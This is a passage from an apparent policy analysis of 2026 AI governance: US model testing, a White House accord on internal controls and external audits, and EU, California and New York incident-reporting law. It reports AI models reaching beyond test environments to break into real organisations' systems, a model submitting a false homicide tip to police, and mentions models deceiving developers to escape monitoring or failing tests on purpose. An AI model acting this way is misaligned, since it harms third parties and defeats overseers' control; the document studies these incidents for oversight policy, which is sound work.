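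The private signing suggests that the second effect was stronger, because Trump gave up much of the credit that a public ceremony might have earned him with conservatives wary of AI. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had written to him in May asking for more oversight of powerful models, and Axios described growing hostility to AI within his party. A more political interpretation is that signing quietly gave the White House a policy to cite if asked about AI, without publicly provoking Trump's prominent supporters in the technology industry, some of whom disliked the order.

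Fear of blame could also produce this behaviour. A major cyberattack would be impossible to hide, and reporters would ask whether the government had known what the model could do. Politicians who expect no credit for preventing an attack may still want to avoid blame for one. The models of legibility bias mostly concern credit for good results, so they may underestimate how much governments will do in private to avoid a visible disaster.

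None of this explains the evaluations between August 2024 and April 2026. A new president took office during that period, removed "safety" from the institute's name and revoked his predecessor's order, but the testing continued. If officials lose interest in less visible conditions when the public isn't paying attention, the agreements should have lapsed then. Their survival is better evidence against the thesis than anything the government did during a scare.

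Security agencies also have different incentives from ministers. The NSA's leaders don't stand for election, and the people they have to satisfy already have clearance to read the agency's reports. Giving the NSA responsibility for hacking tests is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of splitting up tasks, because the agency doesn't also have an investment total to announce, which could draw effort away from testing.

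But the NSA may want the models for its own purposes. It was already using Mythos Preview in April, according to an Axios report that The Daily Signal cites. In a memorandum signed three days after the executive order, Trump told security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. A model that finds unknown flaws can help an intelligence agency break into other countries' systems as well as defend American ones. Early access therefore partly benefits the government itself, which makes this case weaker evidence that governments pursue obscure conditions for the public's sake.

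Companies had their own reasons to agree, including the free security testing that some already got from CAISI and UK AISI. Federal testing without penalties is also an attractive alternative to state law. When the first agreements were announced in 2024, California was considering a bill with penalties, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that testing should happen at the national level. OpenAI publicly asked for a stronger CAISI in the week Trump signed the order.

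The burden on companies still affected the terms. The only major change between the draft and the signed order was a shorter access period, which favoured the companies. According to the Brennan Center, Sacks dropped his opposition after this change. This fits the explanation that governments obtain the commitments that burden companies least. The American government obtained a less visible condition when companies were mostly willing to accept it, but with less of the access time that could delay their products.

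### What secrecy costs

Suppose CAISI tests a model for 20 days and the company then releases it. The testers may have found a serious flaw that the company fixed, found one but failed to persuade the company to act, or missed it altogether. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened unless a later cyberattack reveals a failure.

The federal road safety agency crashes cars into walls, analyses the results and shares them with the public, as the Associated Press points out, so buyers can compare two cars and engineers can criticise the test. Nobody can do either with a classified measure of hacking ability. Companies also can't publicly challenge a threshold they aren't allowed to disclose, as The Next Web observed of the August framework.

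Secrecy affects allies too. In May, a technology industry source asked Axios whether a long American review would stop companies from sharing models with friendly governments. The draft did not address this, and in September the White House asked companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them.

Some secrecy is necessary. Detailed findings could help attackers, and if the NSA published its test questions, a company could train a model to fail them on purpose and stay below the threshold. These are good reasons to classify the tests and some of the results, but not the length of access, the number of models tested or the share of serious findings that companies fixed before release. CAISI published a count of its evaluations in May, when fear of Mythos was at its height, so officials evidently didn't think such figures would help an attacker.

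## The September 2026 White House accord on audits and controls

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits for their most advanced models. Trump had signed the June order on model testing in private, but this time he sat at a table with the executives and spoke to reporters. This made a public event of audits, which are normally a less visible condition.

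### Who signed, and what

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, although both had joined the White House commitments of 2023. Microsoft's absence is more surprising than Amazon's. Eleven days before the accord, more than 100 researchers and other specialists had signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), welcoming public calls from industry leaders to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, with links to posts by the heads of Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

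The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Trump published it on Truth Social, his social media platform. The accord mentions that the measures might become laws or regulations, but the companies' promises don't depend on that.

"Super intelligence" in the accord's title means all AI. Trump signed an executive order the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that the government now prefers the new term in official documents and communications. The accord covers the frontier models that companies are training and selling now, but its title could suggest that it is about future machines, because researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human.

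Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). He also praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", which describes the accord more closely. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

### The four layers

Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to set up four layers of checks:

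1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's abilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, during both training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and they should stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
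3. **An external auditor or evaluator**, independent of the company, assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. If a model gets onto the internet during a test and breaks into another organisation's server, an internal control might be software that cuts the model's connection and sends an alert. The internal team would check whether the software was running during every test and whether anyone responded to the alert. An auditor could stage an escape to see whether the software catches it. The board committee would read the reports and ask why any repairs were late.

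This structure is sensible, and large companies use similar ones to manage financial risk. But it falls short of an audit right, because every report, including the external auditor's, goes to someone inside the company. The independent directors on the board committee may ask hard questions, but they owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. A regulator could act on a bad report even if the directors preferred not to.

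### The dates set in December

The accord had no deadlines. A few days after the signing, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

On 3 December, officials from the task force met the six companies and agreed on the first dates. (The White House listed SpaceX instead of xAI. Musk runs both.) Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company has to do:

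- **By 31 December 2026:** form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the accord.

Oddly, companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need to have the standards for the controls the auditor will assess. This may do no harm if the auditor spends January getting to know the company's systems. It would be worse if the company asked the auditor to help write the standards, because the auditor would then be checking its own work.

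The board meeting is the weakest of the five items, since a company that aims to hold one and fails has still kept its promise. Even if a committee meets in January, it may have no audit findings to read, because its auditor could have started only a few weeks earlier.

The auditor's job also seems to have changed between the two documents. In the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. Under the December statement, companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to a Reuters report quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Assessing controls might mean checking that staff ran the tests the company's rules require and acted on the results. Monitoring model safety sounds more like watching the models themselves over a long period. These jobs need different people, and a company could plausibly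 claim that either one meets its commitment.

### What the audit promise leaves open

A company can hire an auditor by signing one contract, but the value of the audit depends on the contract's terms. The table breaks the promise into nine parts.

| Part of the audit | Accord, 29 September | Statement, 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| **Date of hiring** | Open | Fixed: 31 December 2026 |
| **Who qualifies** | Partly fixed: external and independent, with no definition of independence | No further detail |
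| **Scope** | Partly fixed: whether the controls work | Unclear: "model safety" |
| **Access to models and records** | Open | Open |
| **Standard applied** | Open: companies will meet regularly to set standards | Partly fixed: minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027 |
| **Who receives the findings** | Fixed: the board committee | Companies "aim" for the committee to meet by 31 January 2027 |
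| **Publication** | Open | Open |
| **Date of completion** | Open | Open |
| **Consequences of bad findings** | Partly fixed: the committee makes sure the company fixes problems, with no penalty if it doesn't | No further detail |

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that companies could fulfil the same commitment under the accord through assessments of very different rigour, and customers and regulators wouldn't know how far to trust the results. For example, a company would meet the December deadline by signing a contract on 30 December with a consulting firm that reads the company's written procedures for a single model, interviews a few managers, and sends the board a confidential letter whenever it finishes. Another company would also meet the deadline by giving a team of specialists a year of access to its unreleased models and internal records, and letting the team publish its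 conclusions.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from rules that require accredited assessors, but the criticism is correct. An auditor that helped design a company's controls has a reason to approve of them, and the accord does not prohibit companies from hiring one. Desai also points out that readers can mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for approval of the whole system. Someone choosing an AI supplier would need to know what the auditor left out.

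The AI Evaluator Forum's letter is more specific about what independence could require. Its signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control over their reports and to disclose conflicts of interest. They say no AI company should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on what it finds. They also call for openness about methods, findings and the kind of access evaluators had. The letter appeared before the signing, so the White House and the companies could have drawn on it, and the main conditions would have taken only a few lines of a one-page accord.

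The "minimum internal standards" due in January fill part of one gap, but "internal" may mean that each company writes its own. An auditor could then tell the board whether the company follows its rules, but not whether the rules are good enough. The Seoul commitments similarly let companies set their own risk thresholds. The regular meetings promised in the accord could produce a shared standard, though the companies would be writing the standard they have to meet.

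Access is probably the most important issue that neither document settles. An auditor who sees only a company's written procedures can't tell whether staff follow them, and one who sees only the released model can't examine how earlier versions behaved in training. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) shows that a company can give much more access than this. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish all of its safety information, because some would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive, so outsiders should see the material and publish their conclusions.

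This arrangement settles two of the items that the accord leaves open, access and publication, although Anthropic can presumably still change the terms. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. One reason to question this is that Anthropic is also using the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Whether Accenture would be independent enough to satisfy the AI Evaluator Forum depends on how much other business the two companies do together.

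The accord deserves little credit for METR's access. Anthropic had committed to stronger outside assessment earlier in September, and METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. The accord may also deserve little credit for access at other signatories, since the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had called for embedded evaluators before the signing. The open letter did not cite the leaders of Meta or Nvidia, so those companies may have to change more to comply.

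### The bill that the Senate blocked

In the week of the signing, a Republican senator blocked a bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, that would have made safety reviews mandatory. Warner vowed to keep pushing for it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate did pass two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the federal tax agency. One senator's objection can stop a bill when its sponsor tries to pass it without a recorded vote, so the block is little evidence of how a majority would have voted on AI.

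Bipartisan talks in the Senate had also stalled. Early on the day of the signing, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November elections.

The administration openly preferred a voluntary deal. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance, in remarks that day, praised the administration's policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. There is little evidence that the White House used the accord to head off a law with binding reviews. The Senate talks had stalled before anyone signed, and there is no public record of the White House asking a senator to object to Warner's bill. The accord may still have made a law less likely, because senators who were already reluctant could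 now argue for waiting to see whether it worked.

The signatories and the president's allies disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that it was only "a start". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Sacks had opposed the first version of the June order, but he had much less to object to in the accord, which gives the government no part in reviewing models.

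### Does the accord support the thesis?

The December dates look like legibility bias within a single commitment. The deadline is for six companies to hire safety auditors, which is easy to announce and understand because most people know roughly what an auditor does. There is no deadline for the terms that would make the audits useful, such as what the auditors can see and when they have to finish. A government can therefore get credit for audits before anyone has decided what they will involve.

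Resistance from the companies could explain why access and publication are still unresolved, but other details would have been easy to provide. Each company could have agreed to publish its auditor's name, the scope of the work and a completion date it chose itself. Anthropic had already named its evaluators in October without a deadline. The White House also asked every company to announce a timeline for its safety controls, so officials evidently considered timelines a reasonable request, but they didn't get one for the audits. Perhaps they asked and the companies refused, but a refusal would be hard to justify when each company could have picked its own date.

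But the accord also poses a problem for the thesis. It contains no investment total, new institute or promise of jobs. Trump could have made such announcements at the event, as he did when he launched Stargate, but he asked instead for controls, audits and board oversight. A theory that politicians avoid less visible conditions doesn't predict that a president will gather the heads of the industry to sign a page of them.

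The hacking incidents of 2026 probably explain much of why the accord covered audits and controls. Voters had begun to hear about AI models breaking into real systems, and on the day of the signing The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into such systems. A promise of audits was therefore a visible response to a problem the public had started to notice. This makes the accord weaker evidence against the thesis than a similar agreement would have been in a year without such incidents.

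The follow-up is better evidence against the thesis. After the 2023 commitments, the White House never published an account of what the companies had done. This time officials followed up after nine weeks and added dates. This was a month after the midterm elections, too late to win votes that year. Officials did care about publicity, since they published the dates on Rapid Response 47, a White House account on X, but a meeting about internal controls was unlikely to attract much of it.

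Defenders of the accord can also argue that appointments have to come before standards. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute before it had firm access to models, and the institute's staff later became the main reason companies cooperated. After some months inside a company, auditors will know better than officials which records matter. Audit methods are also immature. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the techniques for evaluating them. A detailed standard written in September might therefore have been out of date by the spring. Demand for audits can also encourage people to develop better ones. Desai describes a new service, from the American accountants' institute and a partner, that combines an established type of security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

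This is a good reason to leave the technical standard open for now, but it doesn't apply to most of the other gaps. Nobody needs a mature science of AI evaluation to decide that an auditor can't have designed the controls, that a government office will receive the full report, or that the first audit will end by a certain month. Financial auditors work under such rules, and Desai notes that the profession has spent decades developing its independence standards. If the task force sets a date for the first audit reports in 2027, it will be asking for something that brings much less publicity than hiring the auditors did.

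## Incident reporting, audits and access in European and American state law

The audits that six companies promised the White House in September 2026 are voluntary. California's legislature voted to make audits compulsory two years earlier, but the governor vetoed the bill. Legislators also have to win elections, so if voters' inattention makes politicians neglect less visible conditions, legislatures are likely to neglect them too. The record is mixed, because the European Union, California and New York have all passed laws requiring developers of frontier models to report serious incidents, but none of these laws requires regular outside audits.

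### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test such a model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

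The Act doesn't define "undue delay" in days, but the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets limits in days. Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't has to show this some other way.

| What the model was involved in | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
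| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. All of these reports go to the authorities, so voters won't normally see them.

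Even in Europe, the requirement for outside evaluation comes from the voluntary code. The Act lets a company do all its own testing, while signatories of the code agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or they have searched properly for an evaluator and failed to find one.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole code by August 2025. Meta refused, though it still has to comply with the Act. Elon Musk's xAI rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright and signed only the chapter on safety and security, the least visible part of the code, which contains the reporting deadlines and the outside evaluations.

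These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. If a company's documents aren't enough to determine whether it is complying, the AI Office can demand access to the model itself, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to examine it.

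This power is the closest any of these governments has come to an audit right over frontier models, because the findings go to a regulator that can punish the company. But the AI Office chooses when to use it and has few staff to do so. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in the week before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). UK AISI, which has no legal powers, had nearly three times as many employees.

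### Access to Claude Mythos

The EU's attempt to get Anthropic's Claude Mythos shows how much a legal power can add. Britain received the model in April 2026 without such a power, but the Commission was still asking for it in the months before its own powers began. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Anthropic had turned down a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI, meanwhile, had offered the Commission access to one of its new models. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would ensure it received access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers took effect in August.

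Anthropic then offered ENISA access, and the two began negotiating how the agency would keep the model secure (Agence Europe, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). On 12 June the US government suspended foreign access to Mythos 5. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, called this the arrival of a "kill switch" Europeans had long worried about. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's offer had still not led to effective access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

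ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September. In The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic but did not specify how long the access would last, how deeply ENISA could examine the model, or what would happen if it found a problem. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that selected partners had received Mythos 5 three months earlier. By the time ENISA had access, a newer version, Mythos 5.1, was already out.

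ENISA gained access 39 days after the Commission received its powers, so the threat of using them may have helped. But the end of the American suspension, which had been a separate obstacle, could explain the timing just as well. ENISA's access also looks more like an arrangement for a trusted partner than an inspection under the AI Act, because ENISA helps to defend European networks, while the AI Office checks whether developers obey the law.

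The Act might not have helped with Mythos 5.1 in any case, because it applies to models that a company places on the European market, and Anthropic wasn't offering this one there.

### How California lost its audits

California's Senate Bill 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. From 2026, their developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they complied with the law. They would have published the auditor's report with sensitive parts removed, and the state's attorney general could have asked for the full version. They would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Incidents included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, if this increased the risk of a catastrophe.

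Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, although eight of California's members of Congress had taken the unusual step of opposing it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. He called it "well-intentioned", according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, regardless of how risky their uses were, and could give the public a false sense of security. He didn't criticise the audits, which were lost because he vetoed the bill for other reasons.

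Wiener tried again in 2025 with Senate Bill 53, a narrower bill. A July version would have required the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they were following their own safety rules. Lawmakers removed this requirement in early September, shortly before the final votes, and Newsom signed the bill at the end of the month.

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model. The report must disclose whether outsiders evaluated the model, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, but the law doesn't require companies to invite outside evaluators. A legislative analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for these documents and only required developers to explain "whether and how"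 they manage catastrophic risks.

California's law improves on the Seoul commitments by making companies' frameworks enforceable. The attorney general can take a large developer to court for failing to follow its own framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). Under the Seoul commitments, a company that ignored its framework risked only embarrassment. But the fines also give companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

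Some of the law's other duties are almost invisible to the public. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The forum post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* says that the summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, and that incident reports are exempt from public records requests.

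### New York's RAISE Act

In New York, the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, by the Democratic assembly member Alex Bores, required an annual outside audit. Lawmakers similarly removed this requirement before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025. The version they passed was still stricter than California's law in other ways. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

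Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after negotiating amendments that replaced much of it with language close to California's. The amendments removed the ban on release and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, as signed | RAISE Act, as passed | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
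| **Annual outside audit** | Yes, from 2026 | No | No | No |
| **Published safety rules** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Deadline for incident reports** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **In force in December 2026** | No, vetoed | Yes | No, amended | No, starts 1 January 2027 |

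In both states the legislature was willing to go further than the governor. This may be partly because a governor answers for the whole state's economy, which in California depends heavily on technology companies, while a legislator can concentrate on voters and donors who follow the subject closely, as Mayhew observed of specialised committees. Wiener and Bores both ran for Congress after sponsoring these bills, so AI safety was evidently not too obscure to campaign on.

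### Why the audits fell away

Visibility to voters doesn't fully explain which provisions survived. It fits the fact that the published frameworks survived in both states and the audits didn't. But the confidential incident reports also survived, as did California's summaries of internal risks, which hardly any voters will hear about. Some of the most famous parts of SB 1047 did not survive, including the "kill switch", a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, and companies' legal liability for harm. Opponents and the press had talked about both constantly. If only voters' attention mattered, these parts would have survived and the internal summaries wouldn't have.

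The burden on companies fits the pattern better. By 2025 the largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks and reports on new models, so a law requiring these changed little for them. An annual audit would have been new and could have exposed failures that a company's own report left out. Liability and a ban on release could have been even more expensive. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), the San Francisco Public Press attributed the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry.

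Lobbying can't be the only explanation, because Maginative reported that OpenAI and Meta had also lobbied against SB 53, which still became law. Companies' opposition mattered more when the governor shared some of their doubts. After the first veto, Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign, and an audit duty was another reason for him to refuse.

The fee for an audit is a weak explanation. The July version of SB 53 required audits only of the largest developers, and the final law reserves its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which can afford an auditor. Staff time and the risk of leaking trade secrets are more serious concerns, but lawmakers could have addressed them by limiting what an auditor may disclose.

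The shortage of qualified auditors was a problem in 2025 and remains one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, concluded that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI. The report describes the law as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies the power to verify what they claim. Public bodies cannot use that power well without skilled evaluators.

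But a shortage of auditors is a reason to delay audits, and the July version of SB 53 had already delayed them until 2030. That would have given universities, accounting firms and non-profits more than four years to train people, with a guaranteed market at the end. Europe's code instead excuses companies that search for an evaluator and can't find one. California's lawmakers could have chosen either option but dropped the audit requirement, so the shortage probably wasn't the deciding factor.

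Legibility bias explains more about incident reporting, because the duty kept its name but came to require less. In both 2024 and 2025, a newspaper could truthfully report that California's legislature had voted to make AI companies report safety incidents. Few readers would have noticed that, between the two bills, the deadline went from 72 hours to 15 days and the definition of an incident became much narrower.

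### What counts as an incident in California

SB 53 requires companies to report a "critical safety incident". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the definition covers loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights, if death or injury results. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely.

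These thresholds produce some odd results. If a model escaped its developer's control, broke into a bank and caused $900 million in damage without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes. But the developer would have to report a minor warehouse injury caused by a model it had lost control of.

After California decided that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face fell below the threshold, Wiener told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener has an interest in defending his original bill, SB 1047, but its wording supports his argument. The bill covered a model acting on its own if this increased the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI could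 still have argued that the risk hadn't increased, but it would have had to do so to the state within 72 hours.

### When Anthropic found out, and whom it told

Anthropic's incidents are a better test of reporting because the company published more of the dates. In the first group, Claude models taking part in hacking exercises gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic and its testing partner had believed the exercises were cut off from the internet.

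| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it told those affected | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins during hacking tests | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July, reaching two of the three organisations | 30 July |
| A fourth break-in | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | By 7 October | 7 October | 9 October |

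The dates for the first three come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic told the victims within three days of finding the break-ins, and the public within six. But at least one break-in had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the first two organisations Anthropic reached had not detected anything either.

The fourth case took about seven months to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's July search missed a set of records, which it discovered while preparing material for METR, the outside evaluator. The company then widened the search from about 141,000 records to 481 million and found no other cases as serious. This is a practical argument for audits, because preparing for an outside review led the company to an incident that its own review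 had missed.

The Philadelphia case was less dangerous but affected people who had nothing to do with AI testing. During an automated test on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a police website to submit an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found that their website had marked the tip as spam and no investigator had received it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the police calling the delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

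Two days after contacting the police, Anthropic published the case along with several others, some involving federal, state and local government websites. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company described the real-world impact as minimal and reported that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency.

### Did any law require a report?

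California's law almost certainly didn't require a report. None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage, and the state had already decided that the OpenAI case didn't qualify. New York's law was not yet in force. Ordinary data protection laws usually require the organisation that held the data to notify, which is little help if that organisation doesn't know about the break-in.

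European law is less clear. The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts the summer's incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If they are right, the law has a large gap, because companies often discover dangerous behaviour in tests. The argument is weaker for a model already on sale, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been available for about nine months when it sent the false tip. But that tip ended up in a spam folder, so it hardly meets the Act's definition of a serious incident.

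The break-ins are harder to dismiss. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, which gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. If the code applied to the three cases Anthropic found on 24 July, the company had until 29 July to send the AI Office a first report.

The Commission acted while lawyers still disagreed. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office's first round of requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

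The White House never publicly asked these follow-up questions about the 2023 commitments, and the Commission can fine companies that don't answer properly. Its officials are also unelected, which makes its role similar to the NSA's in American testing. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups and several researchers warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties still rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations and, if the answers are poor, to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

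### Reports that nobody sees

All these laws share a weakness in when their reporting deadlines start. California's deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident, according to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack, and Europe's runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A company that rarely checks its records will therefore have less to report than a careful one. Lowering the reporting threshold to include near misses, as GovAI recommends, wouldn't solve this unless the law also required companies to keep records of their tests and search them regularly.

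Confidential reports also don't, by themselves, alert other developers. Anthropic began its search on 23 July because OpenAI had publicly disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier. If OpenAI had sent a confidential report to a state office, Anthropic might not have looked for months. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous, combined information about incidents, in an annual report starting in 2027. An office that receives a report like OpenAI's could instead warn other developers immediately, without naming the company.

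The incidents quickly changed the politics in California. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), saying it should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

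Newsom changed direction after a hidden problem became public, as legibility bias predicts. But OpenAI's resistance weakened at about the same time, so the governor also faced less opposition. An executive order can't change SB 53's definition of an incident, and the law's annual review covers which developers it applies to, not what they must report. Only the legislature can lower the threshold or bring back the audits.
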